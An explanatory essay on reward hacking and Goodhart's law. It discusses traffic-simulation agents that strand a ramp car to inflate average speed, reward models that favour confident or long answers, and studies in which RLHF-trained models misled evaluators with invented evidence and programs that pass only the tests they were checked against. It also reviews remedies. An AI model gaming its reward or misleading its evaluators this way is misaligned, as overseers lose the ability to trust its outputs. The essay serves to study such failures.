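Pan and colleagues asked whether agents hack a reward only when the proxy was poor to begin with. For each network size, they took one version of the agent from the first 1% of training and another from when it earned the most proxy reward. They ran each version 30 times and calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward across the runs. The correlation was strongly positive in most cases, but hacking still occurred. Of the environments they tested, only the merge with speed in place of commute time had a negative correlation.

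In Laidlaw and colleagues' data, by contrast, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, as most people would expect. At least three differences between the studies could explain why their results have opposite signs.

The correlation between high average speed and short commutes depends partly on the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues used an imitation of human driving, under which cars on the ramp try to merge. Most of the variation then probably comes from congestion, a shared cause that slows everyone down and lengthens commutes. With Pan and colleagues' agents, outcomes also vary with whether the ramp car gets onto the highway at all. In the twenty-car example, a run in which it stalls for several minutes has a higher average speed and a longer total commute than a run in which it merges. An agent that sometimes merges and sometimes stalls will make the correlation negative if traffic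 is otherwise similar. An agent that has barely begun training might well stall by accident.

The studies also measure correlation over different units. Pan and colleagues compare whole runs, while Laidlaw and colleagues compare single moments, each consisting of a state and an action. Every car that hasn't arrived adds one second to total commute time each second, whether or not it is moving. A stranded car may therefore look no worse than the others in any single moment, and the extra commute time it causes shows up only over a whole run.

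Finally, the true rewards differ. Laidlaw and colleagues describe theirs as commute time alone, while Pan and colleagues also penalize acceleration. If cars reach higher speeds by accelerating harder, a faster run can earn less true reward even though commutes are shorter.

Neither study separates these explanations. A researcher could do so by running both sets of policies through both calculations, with and without the acceleration term. The difference in policies seems to matter most.

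The disagreement also affects what counts as reward hacking. Speed meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy if the base policy is human-like driving. If the base policy were instead one of Pan and colleagues' agents with a negative correlation, speed would not be a proxy, and stopping on the ramp would no longer count as reward hacking, even though it would delay the people in the car just as much.

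### Eight weeks without ramp meters

Many cities deliberately hold cars on freeway ramps with ramp meters, which are traffic lights that space out the cars entering the freeway. The simulated agent also held cars on the ramp, but without limit.

In 2000, Minnesota's legislature ordered the state's transportation department to test its roughly 430 ramp meters around Minneapolis and St. Paul by turning them off. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) compares five weeks of data with the meters on and five weeks with them off, on four freeway corridors. The shutdown lasted from mid-October to early December, and the comparison excludes its first week to allow time for drivers to adjust.

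Without the meters, average freeway speed fell from 53.5 to 46.1 miles per hour (86 to 74 km/h). Traffic volume fell by 9%, and throughput at the busiest times fell by 14%. Crashes rose by 26% after seasonal adjustment. Driving the length of a test corridor, about nine miles on average, took roughly 2.5 minutes (22%) longer, but drivers no longer waited an average of 2.3 minutes at the meters.

So a driver who had waited at a meter and then driven the whole corridor lost only about ten seconds when the meters were turned off. Someone who looked only at freeway speeds would have estimated the loss at two and a half minutes. Other drivers lost more. About 46% of peak-period travellers didn't routinely face a working meter, so the shutdown saved them little or no waiting. Many trips were also more than twice as long as the test corridors.

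Cambridge Systematics measured eight combinations of corridor, direction and time of day. Freeway speed was higher with metering in all eight, but in three of them the average wait at the ramp was longer than the time saved on the freeway. In the morning, metering on northbound I-35W saved 0.8 minutes of driving but added 3.1 minutes of waiting, while on southbound I-494 it saved 4.9 minutes and added 2.8. A manager who judged the meters by freeway speed would have approved of them in all eight cases. In surveys during the shutdown, travellers on I-35W tended to think their trips had become shorter, and those on I-494 tended to think theirs had become longer.

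The evaluation estimates that metering saved about 25,000 hours of ordinary travel time a year across the whole system, worth \$247,000 of the \$40 million in total annual benefits. Most of the total comes from fewer crashes and from 2.6 million fewer hours of unexpected delay. Zhang and Levinson, in *Travel Time Variability After A Shock*, studied the same shutdown on several freeways in the afternoon peak. They value the gain in predictability at about 37% of the gain in average travel time, whereas the official evaluation makes it about a hundred times as large. It is therefore uncertain how much metering shortened the average commute. Zhang and Levinson also find that meters help long trips more than short ones, which fits the surveys, where people with the longest trips were the most likely to think that traffic had got worse.

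This was a single before-and-after comparison, and the weeks without meters came later in the autumn, when days were shorter and the weather was worse. Some drivers also left earlier to avoid the traffic. Still, the fall in speed was large and appeared on every route, so season alone probably doesn't explain it.

In March 2002, the department introduced automatic timing on 30% of the meters in the study area, according to the US Department of Transportation. The new timing adjusted for the length of the ramp queues as well as conditions on the freeway. It therefore used information about waiting that average freeway speed leaves out.

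### Causal by one test, extremal by another

Of the three tests for telling the kinds of Goodhart apart, comparing selected cases with imposed ones supports causal Goodhart. In ordinary driving, traffic is usually flowing freely when the cars average 28.5 m/s, but an agent that produces the same average by blocking the ramp leaves a car stranded. That speed isn't extreme, since all twenty cars could drive at 30 m/s after a merge. Laidlaw and colleagues' results also support causal Goodhart, because speed correlated with short commutes under human-like driving but not after an agent had optimized it. However, they did not compare cases at equal speeds, so this is only a rough version of the test.

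Laidlaw and colleagues blame unfamiliar conditions instead, but the blocking car's behaviour can be hard to tell apart from acceptable driving. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted network in the same situations. For the merge with the speed reward, two detectors based on average differences gave a bad policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one only 53% and 55% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. A detector based on the range of differences did so 71% of the time. The sample had only 23 policies, 7 of them bad. The detectors may have done poorly because cars ordinarily brake on a ramp, and the blocking car is unusual in that it never moves again.

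The effects of optimizing mildly for speed favour extremal Goodhart, because holding cars briefly can shorten commutes. In the twenty-car example, holding the ramp car for less than 70 seconds reduces total commute time. Minnesota's meters, which held cars for a few minutes at most on average, seem to have reduced it too. In the merge simulation, agents that pursued speed but stayed close to human driving did better than the human-like policy. The Minnesota evidence is weaker than it looks. The meters raised speeds, but they also broke up bunches of merging cars and prevented crashes, so some of the benefit would probably have appeared even at the same average speed.

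The agent trained on speed did far worse on commute time than the base policy's average. Independent errors alone cannot explain this, even under strong optimization. The result fits either extremal Goodhart or a causal route by which increasing speed worsens commute time.

The merge therefore has features of both causal and extremal Goodhart. The harm depends on how long the agent holds the ramp car, so moderate optimization can help and extreme optimization doesn't. But the average speed is 28.5 m/s whether the car waits thirty seconds or ten minutes, so no limit on the proxy's value would separate the useful wait from the harmful one. The agent goes too far because it has found a way to raise the average that doesn't require the ramp car to arrive, and the reward gives it no reason to let the car go. Causal Goodhart thus seems to better explain why the agent blocks the ramp, while extremal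 Goodhart describes when blocking it starts to do harm.

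## Confident wording and answer length in language models

Pan and colleagues deliberately chose average speed as a reward, but a language model can end up being rewarded for a correlate that nobody chose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to write answers that score highly with a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. If people tend to pick confident-sounding or long answers, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for confident wording or length.

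This is causal Goodhart, like the earlier padding example, if the correlate is associated with correctness in ordinary answers, changing only the correlate changes the reward, and training then raises the correlate without making more answers correct. Researchers have tested each of these conditions, but seldom all three on the same model.

### Tone and length in ordinary answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models available in 2023 on 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 prompts. They sorted the answers by wording into emphatic ("I'm 100% certain"), hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe"), somewhere in between, and plain statements. Emphatic answers were correct 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%, compared with 25% for guessing.

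So emphatic answers were slightly more likely to be correct. They made up 20% of all answers and 17% of the wrong ones, which implies that about 45% of all answers were correct. Keeping only the emphatic answers would have raised that share to 53%.

Most of the prompts asked for an expression of certainty. Without such a request, only 5% of answers contained one, so the tone hardly ever changed and readers could learn little from it.

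Other studies also suggest that a model's tone is a weak guide to whether it is correct. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) examined a model's explanations of whether political statements were true. How assertive the explanations sounded was only weakly related to the model's internal certainty, and they sounded too sure when that certainty was low. This evidence is indirect, because internal certainty isn't the same as correctness. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, cites a 2023 finding by Harsha and colleagues that models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites a 2025 finding by Jackson and colleagues that models explained probabilities less often when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

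Whether length tracks quality seems to depend on the question. Wang and colleagues note that people tend to rate longer answers higher, perhaps because length suggests thoroughness. But in *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues had a small Llama model try each of a set of school maths problems 100 times, and kept one right and one wrong solution to each. The wrong solutions were slightly longer, averaging 184 words compared with 171 for the right ones.

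### Changing only the tone

Zhou and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant's open-source reward model directly, giving it questions about capital cities paired with replies that differed in their wording. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Hedging therefore lowered the average score by 5.9 points relative to a plain statement, and emphasis lowered it by 3.2.

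To find the source of the penalty, Zhou and colleagues looked at the human comparisons behind this reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic expressions were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty. They may be right, but this evidence is weak because the texts in each pair differ in many ways besides tone. If hedged answers are wrong more often, a rater who looked only at correctness would also reject them more often.

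Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, avoided this problem by comparing identical answers. They appended a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of each answer and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer. Because every copy carried a confidence score, the experiment can't separate a reward for high confidence from a penalty for low confidence.

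Developers also use language models to judge whether an answer is correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five such judges, including GPT-4o, on answers with added hedges or emphasis. Most judges marked down both kinds of answer, and marked down the hedged ones more. Among GPT-4 answers that people had judged correct, Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of the plain versions, 90.1% of the emphatic ones and 47.8% of the hedged ones, even though it had the reference answer. The larger Llama-3-70B accepted 94.8%, 94.4% and 91.8%.

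Human judges in the same study went by correctness and ignored the wording. This doesn't contradict the idea that people prefer confident answers, because tone is of little use to someone checking an answer against a reference. A person choosing the better of two answers on an unfamiliar subject may have little besides tone to judge by.

All of these tests used models from 2024 or earlier. Fein and colleagues repeated the exercise on five reward models, four of them recent and one the same OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. They argue that an unbiased reward $r$ from a model capable of the task should follow the order

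$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I),$$

where $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ an expression of uncertainty. A hedge should cost a correct answer a little and help an incorrect one. Instead, all five models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the right answer carried the hedge and the wrong one didn't, the models' accuracy at picking the right answer fell by 22.6% on average.

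Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, found a more mixed pattern in eight open reward models. They took answers to legal and policy questions and had a language model remove the appropriate caveats while keeping the length about the same. The properly hedged answer scored higher in 21% to 77% of pairs, depending on the reward model, and in more than half of pairs for six of the eight. Unlike a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", these caveats often specify when a rule applies, so removing them makes the answer worse as well as bolder. The two studies are compatible if current reward models penalize expressions of doubt more consistently than substantive qualifications.

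A reward model that scores tone can still be a reasonable predictor of correctness. If it can't identify the right answer, and direct answers are right more often, tone is useful evidence until a language model learns to raise its score by changing its tone.

### Changing only the length

To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues asked the Llama model to make its correct solutions wordier, which then averaged 477 words. If length made no difference, a reward model would pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often with the original and wordier versions.

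The OpenAssistant model did no better than chance with solutions of ordinary length, but it usually scored wordy correct solutions above incorrect ones, apparently because it was rewarding length. Several newer models had the opposite bias, and more often picked a short wrong solution over a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Making a solution almost three times as long can also make the writing tedious, which may explain some of the lower scores.

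A correlation between reward and length doesn't show that lengthening an answer will raise its reward. Scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, had a correlation of 0.27 with length across the varied answers of a standard benchmark, but the model was among those that marked solutions down when Fein and colleagues lengthened them.

The correlation between length and reward also shrinks in narrower groups. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, its absolute value averaged only 0.10 across the five models. Picking the highest-scoring of these answers would therefore do little to favour long or short ones.

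Length also affects reward models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, reported by Wang and colleagues, such models gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same.

### What training does to tone and length

Even if a reward model gives higher scores to a correlate, training may not increase that correlate, because the language model's score can rise in other ways. Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training. Early GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models, before RLHF, hedged more often than they used emphasis. After RLHF, models used emphasis more often than they hedged.

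This seems odd because the reward model they tested scored emphatic answers below plain ones, but the prompts may explain it. The prompts asked for an expression of certainty, so a plain statement was a poor fit, and emphasis scored higher than the other remaining option. The comparison also isn't a controlled experiment, because the companies may have changed other things between versions.

Leng and colleagues ran RLHF themselves on versions of Llama 3 and Mistral that had not yet gone through it. On six sets of questions, they measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is correct at that level of confidence. They also measured how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on the same questions. Ordinary RLHF made both measures worse, while accuracy generally improved.

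The training prompts in that run never asked for a confidence score, so the reward can't have acted on such scores directly. Leng and colleagues did another run with some prompts that asked for one. When they repeated this second run with a reward model adjusted to favour high confidence only on better answers, calibration was better. This is good evidence that the reward's response to stated confidence contributes to overconfidence.

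The best-known experiments on length are by Singhal and colleagues (2023). According to Wang and colleagues, answers in these experiments grew steadily longer during training as the models added repetition, elaborate formatting and empty phrases, and optimizing for length accounted for a large part of the apparent gains from RLHF. If longer answers were more useful, length was partly a means of improving them, but if whoever measured the gains simply favoured long answers, much of the improvement was illusory. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a case from the same work in which the answers became long and their quality fell.

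Models trained to reason at length may show a newer form of padding. Wang and colleagues describe tests in which models rewarded for accurate and consistent reasoning sometimes repeated thoughts or corrected themselves needlessly.

Measurements of more recent models suggest that they still hedge too little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models tend to prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. This is consistent with a reward that penalizes hedging, but it doesn't show that such a reward is the cause. Neither Fein and colleagues nor Liu, Bo and colleagues trained a language model with the recent reward models they tested, so it is unclear how much of the reward models' bias would carry over to the answers of a model trained with them.

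### Convincing wrong answers

Wen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether training can raise approval without raising correctness. They note that people often approve flawed answers when the wording is assertive, citing a 2023 study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo. In their own experiments, they trained for approval without specifying how to win it, using two tasks with known correct answers.

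In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models. One had learned from general comparisons of chatbot answers, and the other from people's judgments of arguments on this task. In the second task, a model wrote programs, and the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for that problem and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because, in a pilot study, people checked programs with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

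They then hired 35 people to judge the arguments, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with experience of Python to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which. Correctness hardly changed, but the evaluators' verdicts did:

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
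|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

The evaluators tried at least as hard on the outputs from after training. They used their full three minutes on the arguments and spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds against 540). But three minutes is not enough to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so the results apply to people who have to judge in a hurry, and much human feedback comes from such people.

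A model might also fail to improve because the task is too hard for it or the training doesn't work. To check this, Wen and colleagues retrained the models, rewarding only correct answers or programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, so the original reward had caused the failure. On a sample of 160 questions per task, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less than in the main experiment.

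Confident wording was at most part of what changed. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case the model made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Consistency and evidence also correlate with correctness, probably more strongly than tone does, which may be why they persuaded people.

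### Passed checks and solved tasks

The programming reward is closer to a scope error than to a wrong feature, because it is based on two tests out of an average of 34, but it had a similar effect. Before training, incorrect programs typically failed an evaluator's first test. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen. The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on testing.

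In one case, the program the model produced after training passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full test set. The program it produced before training was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easy to find.

### When a confident tone helps the reader

An answer's tone can affect what a reader does with it, though it can't make the answer true. Zhou and colleagues studied this effect with a game in which a simulated assistant named capital cities. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and got nothing if they chose to look it up. Half the answers were wrong, so anyone who always relied on the assistant would end with zero points.

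When the assistant was emphatic only about correct answers and hedged only wrong ones, players made the right choice 97% of the time. In a second group, the assistant gave five wrong answers emphatically in the first 20 rounds. Players averaged 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, although the assistant's wording again matched whether its answers were correct. In a third group, the assistant hedged five correct answers instead. Players averaged 66% at first but recovered to 98%.

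A more confident tone would have helped the third group. In this game, relying on an answer with probability $p$ of being correct is worth $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, so it gains points whenever $p$ is above one half. With the answers that Zhou and colleagues collected from real models, readers would gain an average of 0.06 points by relying on an emphatic answer and lose 0.36 by relying on a hedged one. If a model wrote both kinds emphatically, its readers would lose points on the answers it would otherwise have hedged. But if a model were right 90% of the time, readers who trusted every answer would gain 0.8 points per question, close to the 0.9 they could gain if its tone always matched whether the answer was correct. If it hedged every answer and they looked everything up, they would gain nothing.

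In a separate test, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. A model that never hedges therefore sounds confident about everything, even without emphatic wording.

Wen and colleagues' comparison run shows a drawback of ignoring presentation altogether. The model rewarded only for correct answers to reading questions got more of them right, but it argued for its answers poorly, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Better arguments would probably have helped them accept correct answers. If the goal is for readers to know what to rely on, wording that matches the answer's reliability is a constituent of that goal, while confident wording in itself is only a correlate.

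### Causal, extremal or just noise

Out of 1,000 answers in the proportions that Zhou and colleagues found, 200 are emphatic, of which 106 (53%) are correct, and 140 are hedged, of which about 45 are correct. Suppose training leads the model to write the hedged answers emphatically, and the change in wording doesn't affect which answers it gives. Then 340 answers will be emphatic, only 44% of those will be correct, and the total number of correct answers will stay the same. Selecting emphatic answers from the original set favors correct ones, but making answers emphatic doesn't make them correct, so rewarding an emphatic tone is causal Goodhart with an inert correlate.

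Removing hedges doesn't make wrong answers correct, whether a model drops one hedge in ten or all of them, so the failure doesn't require an extreme tone. If the hedges marked answers that were probably wrong, removing them also leaves readers worse off.

Length is harder to classify. The failure is extremal Goodhart if the explanation is useful but goes on too long, and causal Goodhart if the added length is pure padding. Distinguishing the two requires versions of the same answer at many lengths, but Fein and colleagues compared only two, one nearly three times as long as the other. They also measured the reward, not how useful people found the answers.

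In Wen and colleagues' experiments, approval rose while correctness stayed roughly flat. An inert correlate would be expected to produce this result, but noise could produce a similar one if approval was a poor guide to correctness from the start. Before training with the general reward, evaluators judged about 59% of the answers to reading questions correctly. Suppose half the answers were correct and evaluators were as likely to approve a wrong answer as to reject a correct one. Then 59% of the approved answers would be correct, compared with 41% of the rejected ones. If rejected answers were replaced with approved ones until approval rose by 9.4 points, correctness would rise by only 1.7 points, too small a change to detect reliably with 250 questions.

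The rise in approved wrong answers doesn't settle the matter either, because selecting for approval also favours convincing wrong answers. The programs are better evidence that the model learned a new way to win approval. Before training, wrong programs rarely passed every test an evaluator wrote, so selection alone would have had to rely on rare exceptions. These programs may also have been unlike anything the evaluators were used to judging, in which case the failure was extremal as well. Researchers could measure how much of the effect is due to selection by using the same reward to pick the best of many outputs from the untrained model, then checking whether those outputs mislead evaluators as often as the trained model's do.

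## What successful remedies reveal about the cause

Each kind of Goodhart failure suggests its own remedy. If an agent fails because it leaves familiar conditions, keeping it near the base policy should help. If it fails by raising a correlate that doesn't contribute to the goal, the reward should ignore that correlate. If it fails because of selection for noise, a less noisy measure should help. The remedy that succeeds may therefore suggest the cause of the failure, but it may not establish it.

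That inference is weak for restrictions on behaviour, because a tight enough restriction limits harm of any kind. The inequality behind Theorem 5.1 implies that a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 0.04 from the base policy can change the true reward by at most $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$ standard deviations, even if the proxy is the exact opposite of the goal.

Comparing a restricted agent's performance with the base policy's is more informative, because raising a correlate that has no effect on the goal can't produce a gain under any restriction.

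### Restricted agents that beat the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents to maximize the proxy minus a penalty for straying from the base policy:

$$J(\pi,\tilde{R}) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the restriction. The divergence can't be calculated directly in a large simulation, so a second network learns to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of the base policy. The higher the probability it assigns to a state and action being the agent's, the more reward the agent loses there.

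These are the median true rewards from five training runs (higher is better). The last column gives the restricted agent's improvement over the base policy as a share of the improvement from training on the true reward.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, unrestricted | Proxy, restricted | True reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
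| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 | 11% |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 | 124% |

The tomato result shows that training on the true reward doesn't always find the best policy. The base policy in that task was also easy to improve, because Laidlaw and colleagues made it by training on the true reward and then adding a 10% chance of a random action. An agent could do better just by acting less randomly.

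In traffic, the proxy led to disaster without a restriction but delivered 84% of the available gain with one, which an inert proxy could not have done. But the proxy may contain more than speed. Laidlaw and colleagues describe it as average speed and the true reward as commute time, whereas Liu and colleagues, who say they follow the same setup, list three terms in each. In their list, both rewards include acceleration and headway (the gap between a car and the one in front), and the third term is speed in the proxy and commute time in the true reward.

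The restricted agent may therefore have gained partly by driving more smoothly or keeping better gaps, which are constituents of the true reward. To find out how much speed contributed, a researcher could report commute time separately, or train another agent with the speed term removed. (If the longer list is right, it also rules out one suggested reason why the two traffic studies found opposite correlations, because both true rewards penalize acceleration.)

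The 84% also depends on a choice that a real designer couldn't make. Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven strengths for this type of restriction and reported the one with the highest true reward. At half that strength, the median was still −1,350, but at least one of the five runs failed badly. At a quarter, the median was −54,350. Stronger restrictions moved the agent back towards the base policy, with −1,380 at two and a half times the best strength and −1,850 at five times.

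In their theory, the recommended strength is $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which a designer can estimate without observing the true reward of the new policy. With their value of 0.0002 for $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}$, the strength is nearly 0.0002 for a very weak correlation and 0.0001 for a correlation of 0.87. These were the two tightest restrictions they tested, and the restrictions recovered 32% and 67% of the available gain. So getting an improvement didn't require tuning the strength on the true reward, although the size of the improvement did depend on that tuning.

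Extremal Goodhart predicts this rise and fall, but a causal explanation can also account for it. Blocking the ramp is very different from human driving, so a moderate penalty outweighs the reward the agent gets from it. The agent then raises its reward in other ways, some of which help commuters. The sudden collapse under weaker restrictions is consistent with the agent switching strategies.

### Familiar actions and unfamiliar states

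An agent can be restricted only in the actions it takes in each state, or also in the states it reaches. The choice made little difference in traffic, where an agent restricted only in its actions scored −1,290. In the insulin task, the best agent restricted only in its actions scored −74,800, slightly below the base policy, while the agent restricted in both scored −47,600.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain that an agent can give slightly less insulin at every step, which hardly changes its actions but eventually pushes the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost no restriction on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. The insulin result is some of the better evidence for the extremal account, because fairly ordinary individual doses put the patient in an abnormal condition.

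But reducing unfamiliar behaviour doesn't always raise the true reward. Liu and colleagues repeated the restricted training with a more thoroughly trained network for detecting departures from the base policy. In traffic, the share of time the agent spent in situations that the base policy never visited fell from 0.038% to 0.018%, but its true reward also fell, from −666 to −799. The tomato score fell too, while the pandemic and insulin scores improved. The traffic base policy scored −1,004 in this study, so these traffic rewards aren't comparable with those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

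One possible reason is that the more accurate restriction also ruled out some good driving. A penalty for unfamiliarity applies to an unusually considerate merge as well as to a blocked ramp. A designer can use this penalty without knowing what went wrong, which makes it useful but also makes its success hard to interpret.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu and colleagues also propose training the agent against an imaginary opponent. After each update to the agent, the opponent picks the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy under the base policy. In effect, the agent maximizes the sharper lower bound they derived, instead of the proxy minus a separate penalty.

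The designer must assume a value for the correlation $r$. Liu and colleagues tried several values and chose the one with the best worst-case score, which can be done without knowing the true reward. For traffic they chose 0.3, and the resulting agent scored −750, a clear improvement on −1,004. The agent from the older method scored higher, at −666, but that method's strength had been chosen using the true reward.

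Of the eight assumed correlations from 0.1 to 0.8, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced agents that beat the base policy. The worst-case scores were also poor in absolute terms, at 268 standard deviations below the base policy's average for the new agent and about 19,600 below for the older method. A designer who took the worst case literally would still prefer to keep the base policy unchanged.

A second version weakens the opponent by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The opponent can change the weights but not add features. In traffic, the agent trained this way scored at least 0.20 standard deviations above the base policy for every allowed weighting of speed, acceleration and headway. When Liu and colleagues replaced speed with commute time in the feature list, the agent's worst-case score dropped to −0.12.

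The agent's guarantee thus covered every wrong weighting of the features the designer had listed, but not a wrong choice of features. If the list includes speed but not commute time, the opponent has no way to represent a driver stranded on a ramp. The agent still did well on the true reward, at −675, but that reward was not the worst case.

### Language models and less noisy rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a small language model. They used a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as a stand-in for the true reward. The base model scored 16.37. Unrestricted training lowered this to 9.16, while training with the best chi-squared restriction raised it to 16.94. The usual restriction in RLHF, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, raised it to 16.81.

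The chi-squared restriction penalizes answers that were rare under the base model more heavily than the Kullback–Leibler restriction does. If the trained model is 100 times as likely as the base model to write a certain answer, that answer contributes 99 to the chi-squared divergence but only about 4.6 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which uses the logarithm of the ratio (both figures are before weighting by how often the trained model writes the answer). If unfamiliar answers cause the damage, the chi-squared restriction should work better. It did, but its advantage was small in median score and clearer in consistency. When GPT-4o-mini compared answers from before and after training, it preferred the trained model's 52% to 54% of the time in all five chi-squared runs. In one run with the Kullback–Leibler restriction, it preferred them only 12% of the time.

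The gain from 16.37 to 16.94 can't be credited to length, tone or any other single correlate, because reward models respond to many features at once. The language model could have become more accurate while its padding made the answers worse, or it could have improved by writing longer answers that were more useful. The larger reward model may also share some of the smaller one's biases. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a language model directly on the larger reward model for comparison, because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

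The remedy for noise is to average several measurements. Liu and colleagues trained five reward models on the same preferences, from the same starting model with different random seeds, and used their average score as the proxy. The language model's true score rose from 15.97 to 16.12, compared with 16.51 for the chi-squared restriction and 16.32 for the method that optimizes for the worst-case true reward.

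This suggests that noise that varies between reward models was not the main obstacle. The comparison is with other remedies, not with a single reward model under the same training, so it doesn't cleanly show how much averaging helps. Averaging also can't remove errors that all five models share, such as any preference for long answers they learn from human raters. Suppose each model's error has two independent parts with equal variance, one common to all the models and one of its own. Averaging five models then cuts the total error variance by 40%, and averaging any number can't cut it by more than half.

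Collecting more preferences has the same limitation. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) distinguish errors that more data can reduce from errors caused by spurious patterns in the data. More judgments from people who reward flattery give a more precise estimate of how much they reward it.

### Repairing the reward where it misleads

A designer can also correct the reward after seeing what the agent does with it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) automate this in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They train an agent on the proxy and collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy. They use these preferences to train a network to predict a correction, which they add to the proxy. They then train a new agent on the corrected reward and repeat the process.

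If the person prefers the reference behaviour but the proxy ranks the agent's behaviour higher, a correction can fix the ranking by raising the reward for the reference behaviour or lowering the reward for the agent's. The method favours lowering the agent's reward and discourages corrections to pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly. Both choices fit a proxy that is sound in general but rewards some behaviours too highly, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think describes most known cases of reward hacking.

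In the example with twenty cars, stopping a car on the ramp gave an average speed 1.85 m/s higher than steady merging. A correction that deducts 2 m/s whenever a car is stopped there would make merging score higher, but it would also discourage the short waits that reduce total commute time. To handle both cases correctly, the correction would have to deduct for every second each car spends travelling, which amounts to putting commute time back into the reward.

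Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that their method matched or beat every alternative they tried on a set of reward-hacking tasks based on those of Pan and colleagues. It also needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. They simulated the preferences with a standard formula, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with people who misjudge what they see.

Unlike a restriction, a repair leaves the agent free to move far from the base policy. If correcting a few behaviours is enough for the agent to perform well far from that policy, unfamiliarity in general can't have been the problem. This favours the causal account, in which the agent found a particular route that bypassed the goal and the correction removed the reward for that route. However, each round of feedback also shows the designer what the agent now does, so conditions that were unfamiliar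 when she wrote the proxy are familiar by the time she corrects it.

### Making a reward ignore a correlate

Causal reward models address the correlate itself. The idea is that changing only an irrelevant feature of an answer should not change its reward. Let $Z$ be that feature, for example length, and let $T(z)$ be the prompt and answer as they would have been if $Z$ had the value $z$. A reward model $r$ has counterfactual invariance to $Z$ if

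$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad\text{for all } z \text{ and } z'.$$

The most direct way to teach a reward model to ignore an irrelevant feature is to train it on counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ only in that feature, and penalize any difference between their rewards. Such pairs are fairly easy to make for tone, since adding "I'm certain" doesn't change the rest of the answer. They are much harder to make for length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues point out that it is difficult to say what a 100-word answer would have been at 50 words, and cutting half of it will usually remove something useful.

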